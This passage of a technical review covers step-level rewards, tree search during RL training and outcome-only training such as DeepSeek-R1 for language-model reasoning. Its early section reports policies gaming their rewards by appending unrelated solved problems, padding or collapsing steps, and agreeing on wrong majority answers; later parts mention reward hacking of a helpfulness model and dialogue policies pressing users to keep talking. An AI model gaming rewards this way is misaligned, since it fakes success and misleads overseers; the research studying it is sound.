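Written reasons added seven points, while marking steps without reasons added only half a point over judging the whole answer. Assigning credit by step added another three points in its best form and almost nothing in its global form. The AIME tests have only 60 problems in total but make up two thirds of this average, so three points could come from fewer than three extra AIME problems.

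### Three ways the policy cheated

Each reward also had a loophole, and the policy found it:

- **Appended solutions.** The policy attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 where the answer was 204, multiplied a small matrix correctly and received the full reward. With both step verifiers, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The fix was a format check that allows one answer and no text after it.
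- **Step inflation.** The step-augmented reward rises with the share of steps that pass. A solution with 8 good steps out of 10 scores 0.8 on that part, and ten trivial steps raise it to 18 out of 20, or 0.9. A problem that the policy solved in 19 steps early in training took it 39 steps later on. This reward did worst of the four. Selective advantage had the same problem because the verifier missed errors in long solutions, and the team countered it with a step penalty.
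- **Step reduction.** Under the global step reward, the policy put its whole solution into one step. Suppose a group has two perfect solutions, one with ten steps worth 0.1 each and the other with a single step worth 1. Normalising over all 11 steps gives the single step +3.16 and each of the ten steps −0.32, so the first step of the longer solution gets a total of −3.16. A step penalty was the remedy here too.

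Rahman and colleagues also tried skipping the verifier and rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of 16 solutions. This worked for about 150 training steps, until the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Majority voting worked well for labeling existing solutions, but as a live reward during training it rewarded agreement even when the answer was wrong.

### What step rewards add to outcome rewards

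The cleanest tests hold the rest of the training fixed. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent with GRPO. Step rewards helped when added to outcome rewards but did little on their own. The untrained agent scored 46.8. Training on step rewards alone raised this to 47.3, outcome rewards alone to 57.7, and both together to 61.4. Those step rewards came from comparing the agent's work with known correct evidence. When they came instead from an automatic check that needs no such evidence, the combined score was 60.2, and with a language model as judge it was 58.3.

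*LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) builds this ranking into the reward. It centres each answer's step bonus separately for correct and incorrect answers. A fluent wrong answer then gains nothing from being a type of text that the verifier tends to score highly, although it can still rank above other wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.9% on MATH-500 and from 52.0% to 59.0% on AMC 2023.

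Where a field has rules, they can replace the learned verifier. *Beyond Outcome Verification* checks a model's steps as it assesses bias in medical studies, a task with published criteria and decision paths. Step rewards gave an F1 score up to 6.5% higher than outcome rewards, and the model's step decisions were more consistent with its final labels. DM-PRM, Fan and colleagues' method described earlier, showed larger gains on agent tasks.

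### One verifier for training and for search

Outcome rewards are of little use when the task is to prove a theorem, because there is no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a verifier for proofs in ordinary language and used it both as the training reward and to guide search afterwards. The verifier checks for errors throughout a proof but gives the whole proof a single score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound with minor gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

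Mathematicians first scored a sample of machine-written proofs on this scale. The verifier received a reward of $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ was its predicted score and $s$ was the expert's. It could still get full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score while describing a flaw that wasn't there. The team therefore trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

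The policy then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on whether the policy's own score matches the verifier's and whether its assessment is sound. If the proof scores 0, a policy that calls it perfect receives no reward, while one that accurately reports the failure receives up to 0.24. If the proof scores 0.5, the policy receives up to 0.62 for assessing it accurately and at most 0.50 for calling it perfect.

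As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find. The team had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the reported problems. A proof with enough confirmed problems got the lowest score from its analyses, and a proof with no confirmed problems got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

At test time, the program starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that found problems, and has the model write a corrected proof for every pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 analyses, up to 16 times. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, all 64 would miss it about 4% of the time, compared with 53% of the time if the chance were 1%.

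With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. However, the results don't show how much the reward and the search each contributed. The search also works on whole proofs, so the results are better evidence for sharing one verifier than for scoring single steps.

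### Checking a judge's choice with fresh rollouts

A learned verifier can misjudge a step, and sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents ProVer, a method that combines the two approaches. A language model compares a successful run with failed runs at the same task and picks a stretch of up to four turns that may have made the difference. ProVer then restores the environment to its state just before that stretch and just after it, and runs the current policy eight times from each point. If the policy succeeds twice from the first point and six times from the second, the stretch scores 6/8 − 2/8 = +0.5, which ProVer adds to the GRPO advantage of the stretch's tokens. If the score is zero or negative, ProVer leaves the advantage unchanged.

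The team tested this on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, a task of answering questions by searching documents.

| Method | Average, Qwen3.5-2B | Average, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many rollouts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| A language model's marks used directly as step credit | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row shows that extra rollouts don't explain the gain. The method in the third row used the same language model as ProVer, so checking the model's choice helped more than trusting its marks. The choice itself also mattered, because when the program picked stretches at random, the larger policy averaged about 60%, no better than plain GRPO. ProVer generated only 2% to 17% more text per training step than GRPO.

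ProVer measures progress with the policy's own success rate, which Setlur and colleagues show adds nothing to the expected update. Its gains are compatible with that result because training uses eight rollouts per task rather than exact expectations. But ProVer's credit is also biased. With eight continuations from each point, a stretch that leaves the chance of success at 25% would appear helpful 39% of the time. Since ProVer ignores negative estimates, such a stretch would earn an average bonus of about 0.08. The reported error margins come from repeated evaluations, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

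## The case for running the search inside the training loop

Search at decoding leaves the policy unchanged, so the program has to search again for every question. Supporters of search inside training want the policy to learn from what the search finds. Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero played against itself, searching before each move, and trained its network to predict the moves the search ranked highly and the result of the game. The next searches started from better guesses and found better moves, which became new training data.

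The same cycle could help a language model with problems it almost never solves. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. A sampled answer is then correct once in 1,024 tries on average, and a GRPO group of 64 answers has a 6% chance of containing a correct one. A search with a perfect step verifier could resample each step until it passed, which would take about 20 step samples. If training on the resulting solutions raised the chance of getting each step right to 70%, 2.8% of sampled answers would be correct, and 84% of GRPO groups would contain at least one. The next search would need about 14 step samples, and could be applied to longer problems.

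### One turn of the cycle on an RLHF task

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, built an early version of this cycle for language models, called TS-LLM. Each round has three stages:

1. **Search.** The program runs a tree search on the training prompts, guided by a value model, and collects the answers. An outcome model, which predicts the final reward, scores finished answers during the search.
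2. **Imitation.** The policy learns to write the good answers through ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over them.
3. **Refitting.** The value model and the outcome model train on all the answers, good and bad, to predict their rewards.

One of the team's tasks was a small version of RLHF. The policy was GPT-2-small, with 125 million parameters, and the rewards came from an existing reward model trained on human preference data. Each token was a node in the tree, with up to 50 possible next tokens and a maximum depth of 64. The search resembled PPO-MCTS, with ten simulations before each token. After one round, the average rewards on the test prompts were as follows:

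| Policy | Value and outcome models | Reward without search | Reward with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.39 | 2.22 |
| Original | Refitted | 0.39 | 2.48 |
| Trained on searched answers | Original | 1.87 | 2.53 |
| Trained on searched answers | Refitted | 1.87 | 2.67 |
| Trained on the best 5 of 10 samples | None | 1.16 | not reported |
| Trained with PPO | None | 2.53 | not reported |

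Search raised the original policy's reward by 1.83, and imitation moved 1.48 of this gain into the policy's weights. Searching with the new policy and refitted models then added another 0.80. Searched answers were also better training data than the best of ten samples, partly because search was more efficient here. It reached 2.22 with 186 model evaluations per answer, while taking the best of several samples reached 1.52 with 580.

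However, PPO achieved a reward of 2.53 without any search. Feng and colleagues point out that PPO made many updates while their policy had only one round of training, and they expected more rounds to close the gap. The experiment shows a gain from the first round, but not that the gains continue in later rounds. All the rewards come from a reward model, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

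On GSM8K, where the tree was at most eight sentences deep, the benefit of searched data nearly disappeared. The policy trained on it solved 47.9% of problems without search, compared with 47.5% for a policy trained on correct answers from plain sampling. Feng and colleagues got better value and outcome models by restarting from the initial weights and training on old and new data together. With the new policy, accuracy with search was 56.5% using these models, compared with 55.2% when their training continued on the new data.

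### Step labels from the tree

A finished search tree already contains many of the continuations that rollout labels require, so a program can label the steps with little extra work. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, used such labels to train a value model alongside the policy. A step counts as correct if at least one path through it in the tree reaches the known answer. The method then gives each partial solution a value $v_k$, starting from $v_0=0$:

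$$v_k=\max\!\Big(v_{k-1}\pm\frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1},\;0\Big).$$

The sign is positive for a correct step and negative for an incorrect one, and $m_k$ is the smallest number of steps still needed to reach the answer. The steps of a correct three-step solution have values of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is a dead end, two steps are still needed, and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The label therefore combines correctness with progress, but it has the same weakness as other lenient rollout labels.

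The policy trains only on paths that reached the right answer, while the value model trains on correct steps and the failed steps next to them. The team trained three models for two rounds on mathematics problems. The three-test average below covers MATH, a science test and a Chinese examination. The last column shows ReST-EM, a rival method that trains on sampled solutions that reach the correct answer.

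| Model | MATH, before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Three-test average, before | After round 2 | ReST-EM, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% | 24.8% | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 22.3% | 26.5% | 24.2% |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% | 33.6% | 35.9% | 33.3% |

All three averages rose and beat the rival method by two to three points. But two of the models got worse at MATH, even though they had trained on mathematics, and the other two tests have only about 200 and 150 questions. LLaMA's gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model also averaged 29.0% when its prompt included a few worked examples. The second round did make search more effective. Search with the retrained value model reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for a majority vote using the same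 number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the method works on tasks without known answers, such as dialogue.

In *rStar-Math*, a Microsoft Research Asia project, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gains. Their policy wrote each step in words and as Python code, and running the code gave a first check on the step. Code that runs can still be wrong, so the method also used the final answers in the search tree to judge steps. The verifier learned to rank better steps above worse ones rather than predict exact scores, because scores from rollouts are noisy. The team repeated the cycle four times, generating millions of solutions to 747,000 problems.

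Accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 41.4% to 86.4% for the smaller Phi3-mini. With the Qwen model, Guan and colleagues also solved 53.3% of AIME competition problems, which was remarkable for a model of that size in January 2025. But the higher figures include tree search at test time, so they measure the trained policy, the verifier and the search together, not how much the policy itself learned. The method also depended on known answers, and DeepSeek's attempt at a similar cycle that year failed.

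### AlphaProof and the exact checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest parallel to AlphaZero because Lean provides something like the rules of a game. A language model first translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof's policy proposes tactics, a tree search assembles them into proofs, and Lean checks them. Whenever the search proves or disproves a statement, the policy trains on the proof, which helps it with harder statements later.

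The exact checker removes two weaknesses of the other methods. A step can't count as correct just because the final answer happens to be right, and the policy can't gain reward by exploiting a learned verifier's mistakes. Even a badly translated problem can be used for training, since a proof of the translated statement is still valid.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem and kept training on variants of it during that time. The result is strong evidence for the cycle of search and training in formal mathematics, but most RLHF tasks have no equivalent of Lean.

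### Trees inside reinforcement learning

TS-LLM, ReST-MCTS and rStar-Math alternate between collecting a dataset and fine-tuning on it. An earlier version of the policy generates the data using search, so the data may not match what the current policy would produce. Newer methods instead build a tree with the current policy at every reinforcement learning update, use it once and discard it.

Ordinary MCTS is poorly suited to the training loop because it generates text in many short pieces, one after another, while the software that runs language models is fastest when it generates many long answers at once. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that MCTS solved fewer problems than independent sampling with the same amount of compute. The paper's own search needs only two rounds of generation. It first generates several complete answers, then finds the tokens in each that the policy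 considered least likely and generates new endings from those points. If the policy gave one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.2, their uncertainty scores are $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$ and $-\ln 0.2\approx 1.61$, so the search branches at the second. It ignores tokens near the end, where a new branch would hardly change the reasoning.

In training, the search starts with six answers per problem, picks two points in each and writes two new endings from each point. This gives 6 + 6 × 2 × 2 = 30 answers for roughly the cost of 16 independent ones, because the branches share their beginnings. The value $V$ of a step is the share of correct answers among those that pass through it, and its reward is

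$$R=\frac{\big(V-V_{\text{root}}\big)+\big(V-V_{\text{parent}}\big)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $V_{\text{root}}$ is the share of correct answers in the whole group, $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the value before the step, and $n$ is the number of answers that contain it. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ keeps shared steps, which appear in training several times, from dominating the update. With the exact values from the earlier example, and before this division, first step A gets −0.22 − 0.22 = −0.44. A next step that makes success certain gets 0.58 + 0.80 = +1.38. A lucky answer through A therefore no longer earns credit for its bad start.

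Both terms in the numerator measure progress with the policy's own success rate. Setlur and colleagues argue that such rewards only rescale the expected update. If so, apart from the effect of dividing by $\sqrt n$, the benefit must come from less noise or a better collection of answers. The table compares average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Independent answers | TreeRL |
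|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

TreeRL scored one to three points higher than the baseline with each model. Both methods used the same amount of computation to generate answers, but TreeRL trained on 480 answers per update and the baseline on 256, so the extra training computation may explain some of the gain.

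TreePO also branches at uncertain points, but its main purpose is to save computation. A language model stores intermediate results for the tokens so far as it generates text, and branches with the same beginning can reuse them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that this reduces the computation needed for generation by up to 43%. TreePO also estimates an advantage for each segment of an answer. It can use its savings to reduce the computation needed for training, whereas TreeRL uses its savings to generate more answers per problem.

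A third method, *TreeRPO* (2025), branches at every step up to a fixed depth, whether or not the policy is uncertain. It samples several continuations at each step and compares those that share a parent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by 2.9 percentage points on average, and the trained model's answers were 18.1% shorter. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends such comparisons to problems with images.

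### DeepSearch

TreeRL gave up MCTS to save time. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) kept it but used it only where sampling had failed. They started with Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B v2, a small reasoning model whose accuracy had nearly stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They attributed the plateau to ordinary rollouts repeating familiar lines of reasoning and missing those from which the policy would have learned something new.

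The program first samples four answers to each problem and keeps the problems with a success rate below 25%, meaning all four answers were wrong. For these problems, it builds a tree in which each node is a piece of text up to 256 tokens long, with eight alternatives at each expansion. An exact check compares finished answers with the known result.

**Choosing where to search.** Instead of walking down from the root as ordinary MCTS does, DeepSearch compares all the unexpanded nodes at once and picks the one with the highest score:

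$$F(s)=0.4\tanh\!\big(Q_{\text{parent}}\big)+0.01\sqrt{d/64}.$$

$Q_{\text{parent}}$ is the parent's average result per visit, $d$ is the node's depth and 64 is the maximum depth. A node at depth 16 scores 0.19 if its parent's average is 0.5, and −0.18 if it is −0.5. The depth bonus is at most 0.01, so it mainly breaks ties. On very hard problems, the search took about 10% fewer iterations with this rule than with the ordinary one. The team also tried a bonus for uncertain nodes but left it out of the final version.

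If none of the new answers is correct, the program selects for training the one that the policy wrote with the most confidence, measured as the lowest average uncertainty per token. A confident mistake is more likely to be systematic than accidental. Models trained this way averaged 62.95%, compared with 62.09% when the program chose a wrong answer at random and 61.90% when it chose the least confident one.

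The search scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong or incomplete one −1, then passes this result back to each step on the selected path, multiplied by the step's relative position in the path (with a minimum factor of 0.1). In a ten-step path that fails, step 2 gets −0.2 and step 8 gets −0.8. If another ten-step path through the same step 2 succeeds, that step's score becomes +0.2, because a success erases earlier penalties. Later failures can't lower a positive score, but further successes can raise it. This protects useful steps when later steps go wrong, but it also protects a step like A, which leads to a correct answer only one time in five.

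**Updating the policy.** DeepSearch's version of GRPO, Tree-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each step by squeezing the step's score into the range from −1 to 1 and subtracting the average result of all finished paths in the tree. If one path in eight succeeds, the average is −0.75. An early step with a score of +0.2 has an advantage of about 0.95, and one with −0.2 has about 0.55. On hard problems, the published formula can therefore reinforce even early steps that led only to failure, though less strongly than those that led to success. Tree-GRPO also drops the KL penalty.

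When the search solves a problem but the policy still can't solve it reliably after training, the program stores the solution. In the next round, it combines the stored solution with fresh samples instead of searching again. By the fifth round, it had stored solutions for 2,894 of the 8,723 problems that remained.

DeepSearch averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks, the highest result among the 1.5-billion-parameter models in the comparison. The team also continued the original model's training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to see whether more of the same would have worked as well:

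| Further training | Extra steps | Extra GPU hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| DAPO with a KL penalty | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| DAPO with a KL penalty | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

The claim that DeepSearch used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours compares it with the longest DAPO run. It used 2.4 times fewer than the best DAPO run, which was shorter. Neither ratio includes the 24,000 GPU hours that went into the starting model. The fairest comparison is with the 326-hour DAPO run, which used about as many GPU hours as DeepSearch but improved accuracy by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.25 for DeepSearch.

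A basic version of DeepSearch scored 60.27%, lower than the model it started from, so adding tree search was not enough to produce this gain. The new rule for passing results back, still with one reward per answer, raised the score to 61.38%, and separate credit for each step raised it to 61.85%. Changes to the baseline brought it to 62.32%, and the new rule for choosing nodes added the last 0.63 points. Wu and colleagues make a good case for their particular design, but their results show that search inside training can make a model worse if the details are wrong.

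### Preference pairs and conversations

A tree can also produce the kind of data on which RLHF began. Steps that branch from the same point are alternatives in an identical context, so a program can compare them and record a preference. *PRO-Step* does this for a model that searches documents to answer questions. Its step verifier, described earlier, marks each new step as sound or flawed, and the tree search averages these marks with the quality of the final answers further down. The program then ranks the alternatives at each fork by

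$$V(s)=\bar Q(s)+\alpha\,\hat r(s),$$

where $\bar Q(s)$ is the average result below the step, $\hat r(s)$ is the verifier's own mark for it (1 or 0), and $\alpha$ is a weight. If two alternatives differ by more than a set margin, they become a preference pair, and the policy trains on the pairs with DPO. On the earlier example, this would yield pairs that prefer B to A and C to A, without giving A credit for its occasional successes.

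The policy trained with PRO-Step matched the reference answer exactly on 34.5% of questions, averaged over five benchmarks. Without the step verifier, the tree built pairs from the quality of final answers, and the policy scored 32.7%. Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, scored 32.0%. When the policy imitated good steps through ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 30.2%, so contrasting good steps with bad ones mattered more than the verifier did. PRO-Step started from 5,000 questions, while Search-R1 reported about 170,000 training examples.

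Conversation is a harder test because there is no correct answer and the benefit of a reply may appear only several turns later. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat each turn as a node in a tree. A second model, fine-tuned on conversations between players and characters in an online game, plays the user. At each turn it gives a probability $P$ of ending the conversation, and the policy's reward is $1-\min(2\alpha P,1)$. The factor $\alpha$ starts at 1 and grows during training, so the policy needs a lower $P$ to get the same reward. If $P$ is 0.2, the reward is 0.6 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.4 at $\alpha=1.5$.

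A full tree with eight candidate replies at each of ten turns would have over a billion nodes, so the method looks only a few turns ahead, and further at the start of a conversation than near the end. It averages the rewards at the end of that range, combines the average with the immediate reward, and compares the candidates within each turn as GRPO does. It then randomly picks one candidate that hasn't ended the conversation and continues from there. If it looked two turns ahead for the first six turns, one for the next three and none for the last, with two branches each time, the conversation would need 80 candidate replies and 336 further simulated turns.

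Peng and colleagues report better personalisation and longer conversations than earlier methods after only 100 training steps. The look-ahead should help the policy ask questions that reveal a user's interests later on. But the reward measures whether a simulated user would keep talking, not whether the conversation is good for a real user. Peng and colleagues warn that policies can prolong conversations with repetitive questions or by pressing the user to stay.

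### What the research still lacks

Yang and colleagues call the use of search inside the reinforcement learning loop "a largely open research area". They found good evidence for using search during decoding and to produce training data, but only a few methods that build trees during reinforcement learning, and little evidence on how different ways of exploring compare or whether they work well together. For example, TreeRL and DeepSearch used different starting models, training problems and budgets, so their scores don't show which search is better.

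Branching at an uncertain token also doesn't guarantee a new idea. Two branches may use different words for the same algebra, and the policy learns little from comparing them. Yang and colleagues want methods that encourage different strategies, not just different tokens. LATR, a newer method, looks ahead along each branch and removes any that repeat another. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) mainly aims to widen the range of reasoning, and notes that most earlier methods used trees to assign credit or save computation.

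Some trees also provide no training signal, because the branches from a fork all succeed or all fail. *CATPO* (2026) measures how informative each tree is and uses written critiques to repair the uninformative ones. It says no earlier method did this during training.

The largest gap for RLHF is the source of the reward. TreeRL, DeepSearch and AlphaProof rely on exact checks of answers or proofs. TS-LLM used a reward model trained on human preferences, but only for one round and with a very small policy, and the dialogue method used a simulated user. A direct test would be to run many rounds of search and training against a preference reward model, compare the result with PPO using the same amount of compute, and have people judge the answers.

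## The case for rewarding only outcomes

Supporters of outcome rewards would leave out both the step verifier and the tree. They argue that if a program can reliably check the final answer, reinforcement learning can teach the policy to try an approach, check it and go back, all within a single answer. Developers call this training *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Supporters also argue that a separate step verifier adds computation and errors, and that a fixed search procedure may keep the policy from finding a better one. The main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

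### Searching within one answer

The example problem shows how a reward for the final answer can teach checking. Each attempt succeeds 42% of the time. Suppose the policy can write a full attempt and then either stop or start again in the same answer. Starting again once raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.42 after a wrong attempt but lowers it from 1 to 0.42 after a right one, so training makes restarts more likely after wrong attempts and less likely after right ones.

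Retrying helps the policy only if it can tell right attempts from wrong ones. If it always made a second attempt and kept that answer, it would still succeed 42% of the time. If it recognised 80% of its wrong attempts, never rejected a right one and could restart as often as it needed, success would rise to 0.42 / (1 − 0.58 × 0.8) ≈ 78%, assuming independent attempts. Real attempts within one answer aren't independent, which can help, because a later attempt can reuse the parts of an earlier one that worked. The checking doesn't need a separate reward.

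### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with a simpler model, R1-Zero. The team started from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual fine-tuning on human solutions. They suspected that these solutions would limit exploration, partly because people often leave out the reflection and checking that led to an answer.

GRPO sampled 16 answers to each question. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against tests. It also rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, with the same weight as correctness. The team used no learned reward model for reasoning and kept the KL penalty very small (β = 0.001). Every 400 steps they replaced the reference policy with the current one, so the policy could move far from its starting point.

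Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, about twice the human contestants' average of 37.8%. On the hardest level of MATH, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers also grew much longer. The team counted words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one answer, the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and reworked the equation from the start.

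The accuracy figures are much stronger evidence than the word counts. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, and the DeepSeek team doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became common. A model can also write "wait" and then do a check that makes no difference. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such checks had little effect on the final answer. The DeepSeek team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after peer review for *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

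### Why DeepSeek gave up step verifiers and tree search

The team had tried both alternatives early on. The supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives three reasons against PRMs:

1. General reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step.
2. It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
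3. A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

PRMs helped rank finished answers and guide a search, but the team judged these benefits small compared with the computation PRMs added to large-scale training.

The MCTS attempt followed AlphaZero's cycle. The team prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, searched for answers using a pre-trained value model, trained both the policy and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. The cycle didn't keep improving the model, for two reasons. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, so the team capped how far the search could extend each node, which meant the search could get stuck among mediocre options. The value model also guides every step, so its errors directly affect the answers, and training one that is precise enough is hard.

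Long reasoning makes that second problem worse, because a mistake that the policy later corrects reveals little about the final answer. The team's comparison of PPO and GRPO fits this explanation. PPO's λ setting controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions about later text instead of the eventual reward. At the common setting of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH. At 1.0, where the value model serves only as a baseline, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

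The supplement describes the failures of PRMs and MCTS without measurements, and adds that these failures do "not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models". Later results support that caution. DeepSearch improved a small model by using tree search during training, and ScalePRM's verifier worked better as a reward than exact answer checking. Both used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show that DeepSeek was wrong about its own, far larger model.

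### Adding preferences at the end

R1-Zero solved problems well but was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, which people and a language model had rewritten in a conversational style. The next stages were reinforcement learning with outcome rewards and a bonus for keeping to one language, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. A final round of reinforcement learning combined outcome rewards with preference rewards.

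| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After outcome-based training | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After final round, with preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The team used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking. In a run of about 700 steps with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model scored both the reasoning and the summary.

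The last row shows large gains on the two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and no loss on AIME. But the evidence about human preferences is indirect, because GPT-4 Turbo judges both chatbot benchmarks. To train the helpfulness model, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers using ArenaHard's prompt format, and kept 66,000 clear verdicts. Part of the gain may come from learning which answers language models rate highly under that kind of prompt.

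### One long answer or many short ones

R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems with a single answer. A majority vote over 64 answers solved 86.7%, and at least one of the 64 was correct for 90.0%. The test has 30 problems, so these figures are about 24, 26 and 27 problems. Choosing perfectly among the 64 answers would therefore have solved one more problem than voting did. The team says that voting or MCTS can complement R1's long reasoning, so its argument against search covers training but not decoding.

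GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering, and voting over 64 of its answers raised its accuracy on AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On a larger set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Sixteen GPT-4o answers use about 11,400 tokens, more than one R1 answer, but voting over them barely helped. The team thinks this is because independent answers can't build on one another, though the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, without a separate program to allocate the effort.

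### A proof that search can be learned

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn to search from an outcome reward alone. The transformer moves through a hidden tree one branch at a time and is rewarded only if it reaches a goal at the end of one branch. The attempt ends if it tries the same branch twice from the same point.

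The trained network carries out depth-first search, which follows one path to its end, backs up to the last fork and tries another branch. It has two attention heads, components that pick out relevant parts of the history. One tracks the branches already tried, and the other detects dead ends and triggers backtracking. After training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, the network also succeeds on deeper trees.

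If the reward shrinks with each move, the policy learns to try likelier branches first. With three branches that hold the goal with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this takes 1.8 moves on average, compared with 3 in random order. The proof shows that backtracking needs no demonstrations or step rewards, at least in this simplified setting. But every dead end in the tree is labelled, while a language model has to detect dead ends itself in the middle of a derivation, which is the harder part of searching within one answer.

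### Training a model to check itself

Chen and colleagues tested whether that ability develops as a model learns to solve problems. They trained three Qwen2.5 models to answer mathematics questions, and trained separate copies only to judge whether their own answers were right. An exact checker marked the answers, and each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The reward depended only on the verdict. A third set of copies alternated between the two tasks.

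| Model | Accuracy, trained to answer | Trained to check | Alternating | Tokens, trained to answer | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
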